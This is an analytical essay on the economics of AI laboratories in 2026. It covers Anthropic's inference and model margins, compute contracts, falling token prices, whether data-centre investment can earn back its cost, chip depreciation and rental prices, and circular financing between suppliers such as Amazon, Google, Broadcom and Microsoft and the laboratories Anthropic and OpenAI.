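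Most of Anthropic's $80.7bn net loss for the first half of 2026 came from convertible notes, which are loans that turn into shares, rather than from running models. Accounting rules require the company to record a larger loss on these notes the more its value rises, even though it pays out no cash. For example, if an investor lends $1bn that will convert into 1% of the company, and the company's value rises from $100bn to $900bn, that 1% is worth $9bn and the company records an $8bn loss. Tully puts Anthropic's cash from operations in the same six months at positive $3.9bn. OpenAI's net loss for 2025 was $60.4bn, almost $40bn more than its operating loss, and Cape Fear Advisors attribute the gap to the same kind of revaluation.

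Anthropic's 85% inference margin calls for more caution than its operating results because it depends on how the company classifies payments to sales partners. Strauss and O'Reilly (2026) note in *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* that more than 40% of Anthropic's revenue comes through the marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. If these partners kept a fifth of that revenue, counting their share as a direct cost instead of a sales expense would lower the margin to about 77%.

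The improvement also looks suspiciously fast. In December 2025, Anthropic projected a gross margin of around 40%, or 60 cents of direct costs per dollar of sales. Six months later the figure was 15 cents. Either direct costs fell by about three-quarters relative to sales, or the two figures include different costs. Another method gives a slightly lower margin of 70% to 80%. Tunguz, an investor, cites the analyst Dylan Patel's figures of up to $50m of annual revenue per megawatt of computing, at a cost of $10m to $15m.

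All these versions are well above zero, so Anthropic probably does not sell answers below cost. Outsiders can't be more precise because, as Strauss and O'Reilly point out, the company does not report how many *tokens* (the small pieces of text by which it charges) it processes or what each one costs. Oil producers, by contrast, must publish their output and average cost per barrel.

Nobody outside the company knows its model margin either, but we can make a pessimistic estimate. Azhar (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 in seven charts*, reports that models no more than six months old bring in over 80% of revenue, so the models Anthropic sold in the first half of 2026 mostly date from the second half of 2025 or later. Suppose we count as their development cost all the compute Anthropic bought from July 2025 to March 2026, about $8.4bn, including what it used to serve customers at the time. Subtracting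 that and the $2.4bn of serving costs from $16.3bn of revenue leaves $5.5bn, a model margin of about 34%. Including researchers' pay and any compute that went into new models after March would lower the margin.

Amodei's account held for Anthropic by this test in early 2026, although GPT-5 had failed it a few months before. Anthropic passed mainly because its revenue was growing so quickly that the previous year's development costs looked small in comparison. A laboratory whose revenue grows more slowly than its development spending will not have this advantage.

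### The same machines, half empty

Some of Anthropic's improvement came from filling capacity it had already ordered. Zinner reports that the company attributes the lower compute share to revenue growing faster than the cost of that capacity. According to Strauss and O'Reilly, Anthropic typically contracts for compute 12 to 18 months ahead, so its near-term costs are largely fixed. They compare it to an airline, which pays for its leased aircraft whether or not the seats are full.

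In the earlier example, inference on model A cost $4bn and brought in $10bn. If the $4bn is a fixed rent and the machines are full at $10bn of sales, the margin depends on how much of the capacity customers use:

| Share of capacity that customers use | Revenue | Rent | Inference margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $10bn | $4bn | 60% |
| 70% | $7bn | $4bn | 43% |
| 40% | $4bn | $4bn | 0% |
| 25% | $2.5bn | $4bn | −60% |

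Even in the bottom row, each additional answer brings in more than it adds to costs, because the machine is already there and the answer uses little besides electricity. The claim that "every answer makes money" can therefore be true of a laboratory that is losing $1.5bn a year on inference alone, because all the answers together don't bring in enough to cover the rent.

A laboratory can also hide the bottom row unintentionally if its researchers take over machines that customers no longer need and it records the rent as research spending. The inference margin then stays high while demand falls. Revenue per dollar of total compute spending would still drop, so it is the better number to watch.

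That number did drop in the third quarter of 2026, but for the opposite reason. Demand had outgrown the capacity Anthropic held on long contracts, so it bought the $5.0bn of short-term compute that helped push it into a loss. Anthropic says only that short-term compute costs "significantly more" than compute on its long contracts. Cape Fear Advisors note that SpaceX's largest unnamed customer, which Bloomberg has identified as Anthropic, also paid about $5.0bn that quarter. SpaceX may well be the main supplier of the short-term compute, though neither company has said so.

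How much of the fall in revenue per dollar of compute came from price depends on how much more short-term compute cost than long-term compute. If the premium was 50%, the same machines would have cost $3.3bn on long contracts, and revenue per dollar of compute would have stayed at 2.1, so the premium would explain the entire fall. If the premium was only 20%, it explains less than half, and the rest came from other causes, such as more research or less efficient use.

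PitchBook warned in June that a temporary discount on SpaceX compute had lowered Anthropic's second-quarter costs, and that the improvement might reverse once full prices began in July. It partly reversed in the third quarter, when compute took 58 cents of each dollar of revenue, up from 48 in the second. That was still well below the first quarter's 71 cents by PitchBook's count, even at the higher prices. From the end of 2025 to the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's revenue grew more than eightfold and its compute bill a little over threefold. By then the bill had had time to catch up, so timing alone can't explain the improvement.

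The latest growth was more expensive. Anthropic added $3.10 of revenue for each extra dollar it spent on compute in the second quarter, but $1.26 in the third. Nolan reports that the company's adjusted operating margin fell from 19% to 15%, though its profit in dollars rose slightly. Anthropic expects to replace the short-term machines with cheaper ones in data centres built for its use. If the short-term machines cost 50% more than their replacements, the switch would save about $1.7bn a quarter. It would also commit Anthropic to paying for years, whereas it can end its current payments fairly soon. That would improve the margin while the machines are in full use, but worsen it if they sit idle.

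### Whether a laboratory could simply train less

The defenders assume that a laboratory can choose to stop losing money. According to the figures for the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $8.9bn on compute, about $6.5bn of it on work other than serving customers, mostly developing models. (Kahn's larger figure of $9.7bn for research probably includes researchers' pay.) Without that $6.5bn, Anthropic's operating loss of $0.7bn would have been a profit of $5.9bn.

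But customers come for new models, so Anthropic could lose revenue if it ended development. With an inference margin of 85%, losing just under half of its revenue would cancel out the savings. Azhar's 80% figure does not necessarily mean that the loss would be larger than that, because customers naturally move to the newest model when there is one. If Anthropic released nothing new, they could stay with the old model until a rival's was clearly better. Nobody knows how long that would take, though a rival arguably overtook GPT-5 after about three months. If every laboratory slowed down together, older models would stay competitive for longer and all the laboratories could save on development.

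Fixed contracts also limit how much a laboratory can save by training less. Anthropic rents the machines used by researchers and customers under the same long agreements, so it would still owe rent on any machines it freed. It would save money only if it could use them to serve customers or cancel another rental. In the third quarter it could have done this, because it was short of capacity and each machine taken from research could have replaced an expensive short-term one. Cutting training would save less when demand is weak, because the laboratory would have no customers to serve with the spare machines, even though that is when it most needs the savings.

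### Falling prices

In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given score on a benchmark, or standard test, falls about 13-fold a year. At that pace, work that costs a customer $1,300 today would cost $100 a year from now. If the customer bought the same amount of work, the supplier's revenue from that customer would fall by 92%.

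Whether revenue shrinks depends on how much more people use AI as it gets cheaper. If the price falls by a factor of *f* and use grows by a factor of *q*, revenue changes by a factor of *q*/*f*. Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* makes the same point in an interview with the analyst Rolfes, who says that Anthropic can outrun falling prices if use grows faster than the price per token drops. Economists describe the response with an *elasticity* ε, where *q* = *f*^ε. Small differences in ε matter a great deal when *f* is 13:

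| Elasticity | Growth in use | Change in revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 7.8 times | falls by 40% |
| 1.0 | 13 times | none |
| 1.2 | 22 times | rises by 67% |

There is some evidence that price cuts can increase use sharply. Podcast Digest's *Inside Anthropic's $100 Billion AI Compute Commitment* summarises an interview with Krishna Rao, Anthropic's finance chief. According to Rao, when the company cut the price of its Opus models with version 4.5, use rose by far more than the price fell. Customers had been giving hard problems to a cheaper model because Opus seemed too expensive. This is the company's own account of one price cut, and later cuts may not increase use as much.

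AI agents, which carry out long tasks in many steps, also increase demand for tokens. R&D World cites a Gartner forecast that the inference cost of a very large model will fall by more than 90% between 2025 and 2030, but agents use 5 to 30 times as many tokens per task as an ordinary chatbot. If suppliers passed on a 90% saving in full, a task that moved from a chatbot to an agent would cost between half and three times as much as before. Gartner expects suppliers to keep much of the saving, which would make the task cost more.

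The 13-fold figure also overstates how fast a laboratory's own prices fall, because it measures the cost of a fixed level of ability, and most customers move to newer models that do more at a similar price per token. Price cuts and discounts cost Anthropic only about 3% of its third-quarter revenue. If all its prices had been falling 13-fold a year, they would have nearly halved in that quarter.

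Revenue is at risk on tasks that don't need the newest abilities. An accounting firm has only so many invoices to check, so once a cheap model checks them reliably, a better one is worth little more. Dubach reports that Qwen 3.5-35B, an open model, matches Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 on selected benchmarks and costs $0.10 per million input tokens, compared with $3.00 for Sonnet. Those benchmarks don't guarantee that Qwen will check the firm's invoices as well, but many firms will test it at a thirtieth of the price.

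Rivals' prices can be temporary, too. A commenter on the LessWrong post *AI companies are already profitable in the way that matters* noted that the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek was charging $0.87 per million output tokens for its V4-Pro model, after a 75% discount due to end in May 2026. The full price of $3.48 was about 14% of the $25 that Anthropic charged for Opus 4.7, while the discounted price was about 3.5%. Established laboratories also cut prices. OpenAI halved the price of a new model on the day Anthropic published its prospectus, according to Yicai, a Chinese business news outlet.

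Long contracts for computing make it harder to stay profitable as prices fall. If an answer becomes 13 times cheaper to produce, a laboratory can cut its price 13-fold and keep the same percentage margin. But it still owes the same rent for its machines, which can now produce 13 times as many answers, and it must sell all of them to bring in the same revenue as before. Axios' *Don't get used to cheap AI* (2026) similarly concludes that customers' total spending across the industry has to keep rising even as the unit costs of AI fall.

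### What a good margin protects against

A high inference margin lowers the risk of default because most of each new dollar of revenue can go towards fixed bills. At an 85% margin, an extra $10bn of revenue contributes $8.5bn, whereas MoviePass would have needed more cash for every customer it gained. But a high margin doesn't guarantee enough revenue to cover those bills. If Anthropic's revenue stayed at its third-quarter pace of $67.8bn a year, it would be less than the roughly $70bn due to suppliers in the twelve months after September 2026, even before salaries. The company would have to use its savings even if its inference margin stayed at 85%.

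A laboratory's margin can be a misleading measure of overbuilding, because a glut of data centres would push rents down and make any laboratory that could rent at the lower price more profitable. In the example with model A, halving the $4bn rent would lift the inference margin from 60% to 80%, while the owners of the machines would lose half their income. The premium that Anthropic paid for short-term compute is better evidence. Customers don't pay extra for something that is lying idle everywhere, so there was probably no general glut in the third quarter of 2026. The premium is only weak evidence about 2029, when far more capacity will be open.

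PitchBook calculated in June that to justify its valuation of $965bn at the time, Anthropic would need 2030 revenue of $345bn to $450bn and a gross margin of 40% to 50% after all compute. Its margin on that measure was 42% in the third quarter. The required revenue is well above the $284bn that would cover Anthropic's 2030 compute bill if compute took half of revenue. Anthropic could therefore keep its current margin and pay every supplier on time, and its shares could still prove overpriced at that valuation.

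## Whether the data centres can earn back their cost

An AI laboratory can pay all its bills while the industry as a whole loses money, because the data centres it doesn't rent also need customers. The test for overbuilding is to compare what final customers pay for AI in a year with the yearly cost of everything companies have built to supply it.

### Counting each dollar once

Suppose Nvidia sells $1 of chips to a cloud company, which rents them to a laboratory for $1 over their life. Nvidia reports $1 of sales, the cloud company reports $1 of capital expenditure and the laboratory reports a $1 compute commitment. Anyone who adds the three gets $3 of "AI investment", but there is only $1 of chips. (A real rent would also cover electricity and profit, but the overlap would be the same.)

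Fitzgerald (2026) reports in *Follow the CAPEX* that Alphabet, Google's parent company, had $924bn of future purchase commitments at the end of September. Adding that to Anthropic's $900.9bn would count some machines twice, because Google will buy part of its equipment to serve Anthropic. Google will report the same money again as capital expenditure when the equipment arrives.

Revenue can also be double-counted. If an accounting firm pays $100 for an AI tool, the tool's maker pays Anthropic $60 and Anthropic pays Amazon $30, the industry has earned $100 from customers, not $190. The overlap is large. Zitron reports in *Don't Look Up* that bank analysts estimate at least 70% of the AI revenue of Microsoft, Google and Amazon comes from OpenAI and Anthropic. The safest approach is therefore to count only capital expenditure as a cost and only final customers' payments as revenue.

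Published totals for capital expenditure in 2026 still range from $720bn to $1tn because they cover different things. Fitzgerald's figure of $720bn to $740bn covers all planned capital expenditure by Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta, including Amazon's warehouses. EconoTimes' *Big Tech Earnings Put AI Returns in Focus Ahead of Fed Decision* (2026) notes that an estimate of nearly $800bn for the hyperscalers also includes finance leases and customer prepayments.

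The $1tn figure comes from Goldman Sachs' *Global AI Investment Is Forecast to Exceed $1 Trillion in 2026* (2026), which includes private and foreign companies. The report subtracts the hyperscalers' 2022 spending and, where it can, leaves out finance leases to avoid counting hardware twice. *Tracking Trillions* (Lee and Greenbaum, 2026), also from Goldman Sachs, starts from forecasts of Nvidia's sales and reaches $765bn. This total is the most useful here because Lee and Greenbaum divide it into chips and other computing equipment ($494bn), data centres ($232bn) and power supply ($39bn).

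### The yearly cost of one year's building

An investor who puts K into a data centre needs the money back, plus a return on whatever is still outstanding. If the investment earns the same amount every year for *n* years, and the investor wants a yearly return of *r*, the amount needed is

yearly payment = K × *r* / (1 − (1 + *r*)^−*n*)

By the formula for a mortgage payment, recovering $765bn with a 10% return requires about $308bn a year over three years, $202bn over five or $176bn over six.

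These figures are calculated as if buildings wore out as fast as chips. Lee and Greenbaum write that companies usually spread the cost of buildings over about 20 years and of power systems over 25 or more. With those lifespans, earning back the cost takes $27bn a year for the buildings and $4bn for the power supply, before running costs. The $39bn pays for roughly 16 gigawatts, which would use about $10bn of electricity a year at $70 a megawatt-hour. Staff, repairs and insurance might add $15bn a year, if they cost 2% of the investment.

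| Life of the chips | Chips alone, per year | With buildings, power and running costs |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $199bn | $255bn |
| 4 years | $156bn | $212bn |
| 5 years | $130bn | $187bn |
| 6 years | $113bn | $170bn |

The buildings may not last 20 years either. According to Lee and Greenbaum, some data centres designed less than two years ago may lack the power and cooling for the next generation of chips. But halving the life of every building would add only about $11bn a year, compared with $85bn for halving the life of the chips from six years to three.

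### How long a chip keeps earning

Michael Burry, an investor known for betting against American mortgages before 2008, says the big technology companies overestimate how long their chips will last. He estimates that they will understate depreciation by $176bn between 2026 and 2028, and calls the practice "one of the more common frauds of the modern era" (Duprey, 2026, *Michael Burry Warned AI Chips Would Lose Value Fast*).

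Depreciation is the part of a machine's price that a company counts as a cost each year. A $60,000 chip costs $10,000 a year over six years or $20,000 a year over three. Assuming the longer life raises reported profits at first and lowers them later, but it doesn't change the cash spent or the total depreciation. If Burry is right only about the accounting, investors who trusted the early profits have probably overpaid for the shares. The data centres are bad investments only if the chips stop earning before they have earned back their cost. Rajgopal makes a similar distinction in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* (2026), and adds that a company can depreciate a chip sensibly and still earn too little on it.

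Accounting changes give Burry some support. Alphabet spreads the cost of servers over six years, but in 2025 Amazon cut the period for some of its servers from six years to five, citing the pace of AI development. *AI Capex Arms Race* (Dubach, 2026) reports that Amazon had already taken a $920m charge for retiring equipment early. A shorter server life lowers reported profit, so Amazon had no reason to exaggerate the problem. However, Burry's case depends on a server life closer to three years.

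The chips themselves last longer than that. *How Long Does a GPU Last?* (Zeoli, 2026) notes that Google shut down its last P100 chips in September 2026, nine years after Nvidia launched them, and that Microsoft retired the V100 eight years after its launch. Some of those chips were younger, because cloud companies kept buying them after launch. At one American research centre, less than 1% of newer Nvidia chips needed replacing each year.

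Rental prices are the best public evidence of whether anyone will pay for an old chip. *The Great GPU Shortage* (SemiAnalysis) surveys people who sign rental contracts, and *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı, 2026) tracks advertised prices. *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026) reports hourly rates from Ornn, which sells price data. The H100 in the table is an Nvidia chip from 2022.

| Chips and kind of price | Earlier rent per hour | Later rent per hour |
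|---|---|---|
| H100, one-year contract (SemiAnalysis) | $1.70, October 2025 | $2.35, March 2026 |
| H100, by the hour (정) | $2.69, August 2026 | $3.28, September 2026 |
| Chips from 2020 to 2023, advertised (Sarı) | $1.35, October 2024 | $1.60, November 2026 |
| Older chips, advertised (Sarı) | $1.77, October 2024 | $1.06, November 2026 |

Rents for Nvidia's Hopper chips, the H100 and its relatives, rose after the next generation shipped, although Nvidia's head, Jensen Huang, had joked that by then "you couldn't give Hoppers away". This rise is strong evidence against a three-year life for chips bought in 2022 and 2023. Its size is less certain, because measures of rent disagree. In mid-October, H100s rented for $2.74 an hour in completed transactions, but the middle advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026).

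Rents are weaker evidence about chips bought today. SemiAnalysis attributes the rise partly to a shortage of memory, which made new servers so expensive that some operators delayed or abandoned their plans. Customers who couldn't get new chips rented old ones. Even so, rents for the oldest group in the table fell 40%, and Duprey expects supplies of Nvidia's new Rubin chips could weaken demand for the H100 as well.

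Resale prices are even weaker evidence. Spheron's *NVIDIA H100 GPU Price 2026* (2026) found H100s on sale for $25,000 to $35,000 in July, which doesn't look like a collapse. But these are asking prices collected by a company that rents out chips, and Rajgopal warns that few used AI chips are resold.

Both sides may be partly right, because a chip can work for six years but earn most of its money in the first three. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* gives estimated prices for long contracts. They imply that three to five years from now an H100 will rent for 47% of its present price, and a B200, from the following generation, for 31%. Those are falls of roughly 17% and 25% a year.

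If rents fall by 20% a year, the $494bn of computing equipment has to earn about $174bn in its first year to pay for itself over six years, compared with $113bn if rents stay steady. It would also need to earn about $174bn in the first year if rents stayed steady but the equipment lasted only three and a half years. An accountant can therefore defend a six-year useful life, but weak income in the first two years should already worry investors.

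### Full machines, idle machines and late buildings

The yearly cost of a chip, divided by the hours for which somebody rents it, gives the rent it needs. Lee and Greenbaum put the price of a Rubin chip at $80,500, including its share of the server. Adding buildings, power and running costs in the same proportions as before gives these break-even rents per hour:

| Life of the chip | Rented all the time | Rented 80% of the time | Rented half the time |
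|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $4.75 | $5.93 | $9.49 |
| 5 years | $3.47 | $4.34 | $6.95 |
| 6 years | $3.16 | $3.95 | $6.32 |

According to Ornn, the older B200 rented for $6.75 an hour in September. At that price, even a chip with a three-year life would pay for itself if customers rented it 80% of the time.

But most capacity goes to customers on long contracts, which are cheaper. Ornn puts the five-year price of a B200 at 54% of its one-month price. If the one-month price is close to $6.75, the five-year price is about $3.60, barely above the $3.47 a fully rented chip needs to earn. Rubin is faster and should rent for more, and SemiAnalysis puts the yearly return on five-year contracts in the teens. The owners probably make money on these contracts, but they have little room for rents to fall when the contracts expire.

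In 2026 there was little sign that AI chips were sitting idle. Nvidia's finance chief said in August that its chips were "fully utilized across every cloud we serve" and that supply would stay short until at least January 2028. Nvidia has an interest in saying so, but Ornn independently found that customers were renting 90% of the listed A100s, a chip from 2020, in September, up from 74% in March, even though more were on offer.

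Customers may not be using all the machines they rent. SemiAnalysis reports that customers were refusing to give up capacity and some were subletting it. Zitron argues that the industry mistakes scarce chips for overwhelming demand. He has a point, since customers who hoard machines in a shortage will release them when it ends, just as new supply arrives. But few customers would pay today's rents for long to keep machines idle, so hoarding is unlikely to explain most of the demand.

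Other chips stand idle for lack of powered buildings to put them in. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said in the autumn of 2025 that the company had chips it couldn't plug in for this reason. A year later, Microsoft cut its spending plan for 2026 by $5bn because other companies were late in delivering capacity. Lee and Greenbaum blame such delays on queues for grid connections, slow permits and shortages of skilled workers and transformers. Local opposition had also blocked $18bn of American projects by March 2025 and delayed another $46bn, according to Data Center Watch, a research project.

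A delay in getting electricity is expensive if the chips have already arrived. Suppose a company buys $10bn of chips that can be rented out for five years, but they sit idle for the first year because there is no power. To earn a 10% annual return, the company must now recover $11bn in four years, which takes $3.5bn a year instead of $2.6bn. Its competitors benefit because having fewer chips in use keeps rents high. Widespread delays therefore make a glut less likely in the near term, but some owners' chips lose value before they earn anything.

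### What final customers pay

Full data centres don't prove that customers are paying for them, because a laboratory can pay its rent with investors' money.

Anthropic booked $33.2bn in the first nine months of 2026 and would add about $20bn in the fourth quarter at October's pace. OpenAI expects $36bn for the year. Zitron's figures imply that Microsoft has about $10bn of AI sales to customers other than OpenAI. A guess of $40bn for Microsoft, Google, Amazon and all other suppliers combined brings total AI sales for 2026 to about $130bn.

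It would be unfair to compare that with the cost of everything bought by the end of 2026, because much of it isn't running yet. Goldman Sachs estimates that AI investment since 2022 will reach $1.8tn by the end of the year, including the $1tn for 2026, so about $0.8tn was in place when the year began. Assuming the same mix of assets and chips that last five years, that $0.8tn costs about $195bn a year.

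Customers cover a third of the $195bn if half of the $130bn goes on compute, and 45% if two-thirds does. By this rough estimate, the industry did not earn back its costs in 2026, even before counting that year's new machines.

Once the $1tn from 2026 is in service, the yearly cost rises to about $440bn. If half of what customers pay goes towards that cost, they would have to spend $880bn a year to cover it. In the autumn they were spending at a rate of about $170bn a year, so their spending would have to grow about fivefold. If all the new capacity is running by the end of 2028, spending would have to more than double each year. The two laboratories have easily grown that fast so far, but few large businesses have ever sustained that rate.

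The $1.8tn is probably somewhat too high for this purpose. It seems to include chip factories in Asia, whose cost is already included in the price of the chips. It also includes machines that Meta and Google use for their own advertising, and no AI customer pays for those machines directly.

### Three published estimates

Several well-known estimates of whether the data centres can earn back their cost seem to contradict one another, mostly because they count different things.

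In 2023, David Cahn, a partner at the investment firm Sequoia, estimated how much revenue is needed to earn back spending on AI chips. According to *Lessons from David Cahn*, he assumed that every dollar spent on chips needs about another dollar for energy, and that the companies using the chips need a 50% margin. A dollar of chips therefore leads to about two dollars of costs and requires four dollars of revenue, so $50bn of chips requires $200bn. He raised the total to $600bn, which corresponds to $150bn of chips, in Sequoia's *AI's $600B Question* in June 2024.

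The $600bn is the revenue that one year's purchases must bring in over their whole life, or $120bn a year over five years. Dubach, like many others, treats it as a yearly requirement, which would be right only if companies kept buying the same amount every year. Customers now spend more than $120bn a year, so the gap Cahn saw in 2024 has closed, but a larger one has replaced it. Nvidia's data-centre sales reached $89bn in one quarter of 2026. By Cahn's method, a year of purchases at that pace would need to bring in $1.4tn over their life, or $285bn a year.

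Bain's *How Can We Meet AI's Insatiable Demand for Compute Power?* (2025) assumes that cloud companies can sustain about $1 of capital expenditure for every $4 of revenue. At that ratio, spending $500bn a year by 2030 would require $2tn of yearly revenue. Bain could find only $1.2tn, even assuming that companies moved all their own computing to the cloud and reinvested their savings from AI.

Spending passed $500bn four years early. At Bain's ratio of revenue to spending, the $765bn for 2026 would require about $3.1tn of revenue, roughly 18 times what customers now pay. But a ratio taken from a settled business overstates the revenue a fast-growing one needs immediately. Amazon's cloud division spent $51bn on capital expenditure in the third quarter, well over a third of its revenue for all of 2025, because it is building for later customers. Bain's ratio is better suited to judging whether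 the spending can continue for a decade than whether the machines bought in 2026 will earn back their cost.

Analysts at JPMorgan calculated in November 2025 that a 10% return on AI investment through 2030 would require about $650bn of revenue a year, indefinitely. They expected roughly $5tn of investment. A 10% return on that is $500bn a year, which leaves $150bn for electricity, staff and new chips. If chips last five years and the mix of assets is the same as in Lee and Greenbaum's estimate, $5tn of investment would cost more than $1.2tn a year, including running costs. JPMorgan's figure therefore looks low unless the chips last much longer or somebody else pays to replace them.

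| Estimate | Investment it covers | Revenue required |
|---|---|---|
| Sequoia, 2024 | one year's purchases, $150bn of it chips | $600bn in total |
| Bain, 2025 | $500bn every year by 2030 | $2tn a year |
| JPMorgan, 2025 | about $5tn through 2030 | $650bn a year, indefinitely |
| Recovery formula, five-year chips | $765bn in 2026 | $187bn a year, or $374bn if half of revenue goes on compute |

Zitron estimates that $1tn of chips needs $360bn to $435bn of compute revenue a year, and the formula's figure of $378bn is within that range. Sceptics and defenders can therefore agree on the cost and still disagree about how many customers there will be.

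### Gains that never appear as AI sales

Meta plans to spend $135bn to $145bn in 2026, and Rajgopal notes that it rents no computing power to outsiders. Meta expects much of the benefit to come from better-chosen advertisements. Google gains in the same way, and all the big companies use AI for their own programming and office work. Leaving these gains out would make the investment look worse than it is.

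Zitron denies that the hidden gains amount to much, because he thinks the companies would publish them if they did. That is too strong, since a company may not want to show rivals what works. But defenders of the investment can't assume that hidden gains are large enough to fill the gap between revenue and cost.

An advertising company can measure the gain from a new AI system by keeping some users on the older one and comparing the results. If the new system raises revenue by 5% at a company with $200bn of sales, the gain is $10bn, less any extra costs. If $4bn of the $10bn came from advertisers who moved their budgets from a rival, the industry's revenue has risen by only $6bn.

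Subtracting the roughly $32bn that Meta spent in 2022 from the midpoint of its 2026 spending plan leaves $108bn for AI. If the chips last five years, this investment costs about $26bn a year, so covering it would take a gain equal to 13% of Meta's 2025 revenue of about $201bn. Better advertising could plausibly raise revenue by that much over a few years. The investment planned for 2027 would then require a further increase.

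Savings on staff are smaller. If a company employs 100,000 programmers at $250,000 a year each and AI saves a tenth of their time, it gains at most $2.5bn a year, and less if they spend the saved time waiting for someone to check the code.

A dollar of such gains is worth more to the owners than a dollar of AI sales, because no laboratory takes a share of it. If the gains came to $50bn a year across the industry, they would cover about a ninth of the $440bn yearly cost. Customers would then have to spend $780bn a year instead of $880bn, which is still more than four times what they pay now.

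## Who finances the spending and who bears the losses

Customers paid roughly $130bn for AI in 2026, while companies spent about $1tn building capacity to serve them. Large technology companies covered part of the gap from their profits, and investors and lenders covered the rest. If customer spending never catches up, the losses will fall unevenly, because some of these companies depend on the same AI laboratory in three or four ways.

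### Mapping the money

Separate lists of each company's lenders, shareholders, customers and debt guarantors can reveal overlaps. A supplier that appears on several lists could lose a customer, a loan and an investment on the same day. Reading both sides' documents also helps. Cape Fear Advisors found that Broadcom referred only to "a customer" in the official filing about a guarantee it had given, but named Anthropic in the press release.

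Anthropic's main suppliers are also among its largest owners. Amazon holds 14.6% of the company and Google 13.4% (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO*). Google bought part of its stake in November 2026, when Anthropic sold $26.0bn of shares to seven suppliers. The other six were AMD, Broadcom, Microsoft, Nvidia and the chip manufacturers Micron and TSMC (Anthropic, 2026). The shares sold in November carry no vote, so the suppliers can't use them to make Anthropic buy more compute.

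Several of the same companies lend to Anthropic or have promised to. Zinner reports that Amazon held $6.2bn of interest-free loans to Anthropic at the time of the October filing and had agreed to provide up to $15bn more. Google had agreed to provide up to $20bn more, though its share purchase in November probably cut that to about $10bn. Broadcom offers up to $42bn.

Broadcom is also the main guarantor. A *special-purpose vehicle*, a company that exists only to own assets and borrow against them, has bought Google's chips and leases them to Anthropic. Cape Fear Advisors estimates the vehicle's debt at about $35bn, of which Broadcom guarantees $29bn. Forkast counts $71bn of such debt, but about half is from a second deal that was still preliminary.

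Amazon, Google and Microsoft are also buyers, because they use Claude in their own products. Their marketplaces also handled about 44% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Most of that money came from the marketplaces' customers, so the three companies matter more as sales channels than as final buyers.

OpenAI has published no prospectus, so less is known about who finances it. Microsoft owned about 27% after OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, and later funding rounds have reduced that share. In early 2026 Amazon promised up to $50bn and Nvidia $30bn, together about two-thirds of the $122bn that OpenAI raised in that round. SoftBank put in another $30bn.

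Microsoft is also OpenAI's largest supplier. According to Cape Fear Advisors, payments to Microsoft made up close to half of OpenAI's $34bn of costs in 2025. Microsoft and SoftBank were customers too, but they accounted for only 9% of OpenAI's revenue. OpenAI paid Microsoft more than $50 for every dollar Microsoft spent on OpenAI's products.

OpenAI's suppliers, and their own suppliers, do much of the borrowing on its behalf. In Abilene, Texas, the developer Crusoe is building data centres for Oracle, which rents them to OpenAI. Crusoe's lenders therefore depend on OpenAI even though they have not lent to it. *Concentration Risk* (Zitron, 2026) cites people familiar with the site who said that at most four of its eight buildings were working in September 2026. If they are right, a company in this chain is probably paying interest on buildings that bring in no rent.

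### When a supplier funds its own customer

In *circular financing*, a supplier gives or lends money to a customer, who spends it on the supplier's products. The part of the sales that the supplier pays for itself is

self-funded share = F × *u* / S

where F is the money it provides, *u* is the fraction that the customer spends with it, and S is its sales to that customer over the same period.

Suppose a chip maker invests $30bn in a laboratory that buys $100bn of its chips. If the laboratory spends the full $30bn on those chips, the chip maker has financed 30% of the sales. If the laboratory spends only 40% of the investment on chips and the rest on salaries and electricity, the share is 12%. If the chip maker sells $400bn of chips across all its customers, the full $30bn is 7.5% of its total sales.

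The effect on profit can be larger. If the chips that the laboratory bought with the $30bn cost $7.5bn to make, the chip maker reports a gross profit of $22.5bn and also owns $30bn of shares. Investors who mistook the $22.5bn for a lasting yearly profit, and paid 20 times profit, would add $450bn to the chip maker's value. If the laboratory then failed, the chip maker would write off the shares, having lost only the $7.5bn it spent making the chips, but investors would have lost far more.

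Circular financing can also inflate demand. The laboratory buys more chips than it could otherwise afford, other suppliers see the sales and expand, and the chip maker's higher share price makes it easier to fund the next customer.

Defenders reply that this is ordinary supplier credit, like a car maker lending to its buyers or a seed merchant letting a farmer pay after the harvest. The farmer's demand for seed is real because the money to repay the merchant comes from people who buy the crop. Telecoms suppliers made the same argument in the 1990s, but their customers mostly failed to earn the revenue they needed to repay the loans.

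What separates the two cases is whether final customers pay the bill. In the notation of the earlier formulas, a laboratory's coverage is

coverage = (R − O) / B

where R is revenue from outside customers, O is costs other than compute and B is the compute bill. At 1 or above, customers cover the whole bill and the supplier's money only brings purchases forward. Below 1, the laboratory needs new funding to keep buying. A young company can reasonably be below 1 for a while, so the trend matters as well.

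Excluding the non-cash donation charge, Anthropic's coverage rose from about 0.5 in the first quarter of 2026 to just over 1.1 in the third, a narrow pass. If its suppliers' purchases for their own use made up more than about 8% of its revenue, revenue from outside customers would not have covered its costs.

OpenAI expects to spend about $50bn on compute in 2026 and to use up $45bn of cash, so after other costs its customers pay for about a tenth of its compute. For now, its purchases depend on investors, the largest of which are also its suppliers. OpenAI does have real customers, though, and its revenue may catch up with its spending.

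In November, outside investors bought $93.5bn of Anthropic shares at $83 each, the same price the seven suppliers paid. The suppliers were therefore not the only ones willing to pay that price, though outsiders can be wrong about it too.

### What the suppliers have put in

The table compares the money that suppliers have provided or promised with what the laboratories have agreed to buy from them.

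| Supplier and laboratory | Money provided or promised | Purchases agreed | Most that the supplier could be paying for itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Anthropic | about $33bn | at least $121.3bn | 27% |
| Amazon, Anthropic | about $18bn | at least $110bn | 16% |
| Broadcom, Anthropic | up to $42bn | $125.2bn | 34% |
| Amazon, OpenAI | up to $50bn | $138bn | 36% |
| Microsoft, OpenAI | about $13bn | $250bn | 5% |

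The true shares are lower, because the laboratories spent some of the older investments before these contracts began and paid some of the money to other suppliers. Undrawn credit from Google and Amazon could raise their shares again. But the laboratories must still get most of the money for each contract from other sources, so the suppliers are not simply buying from themselves.

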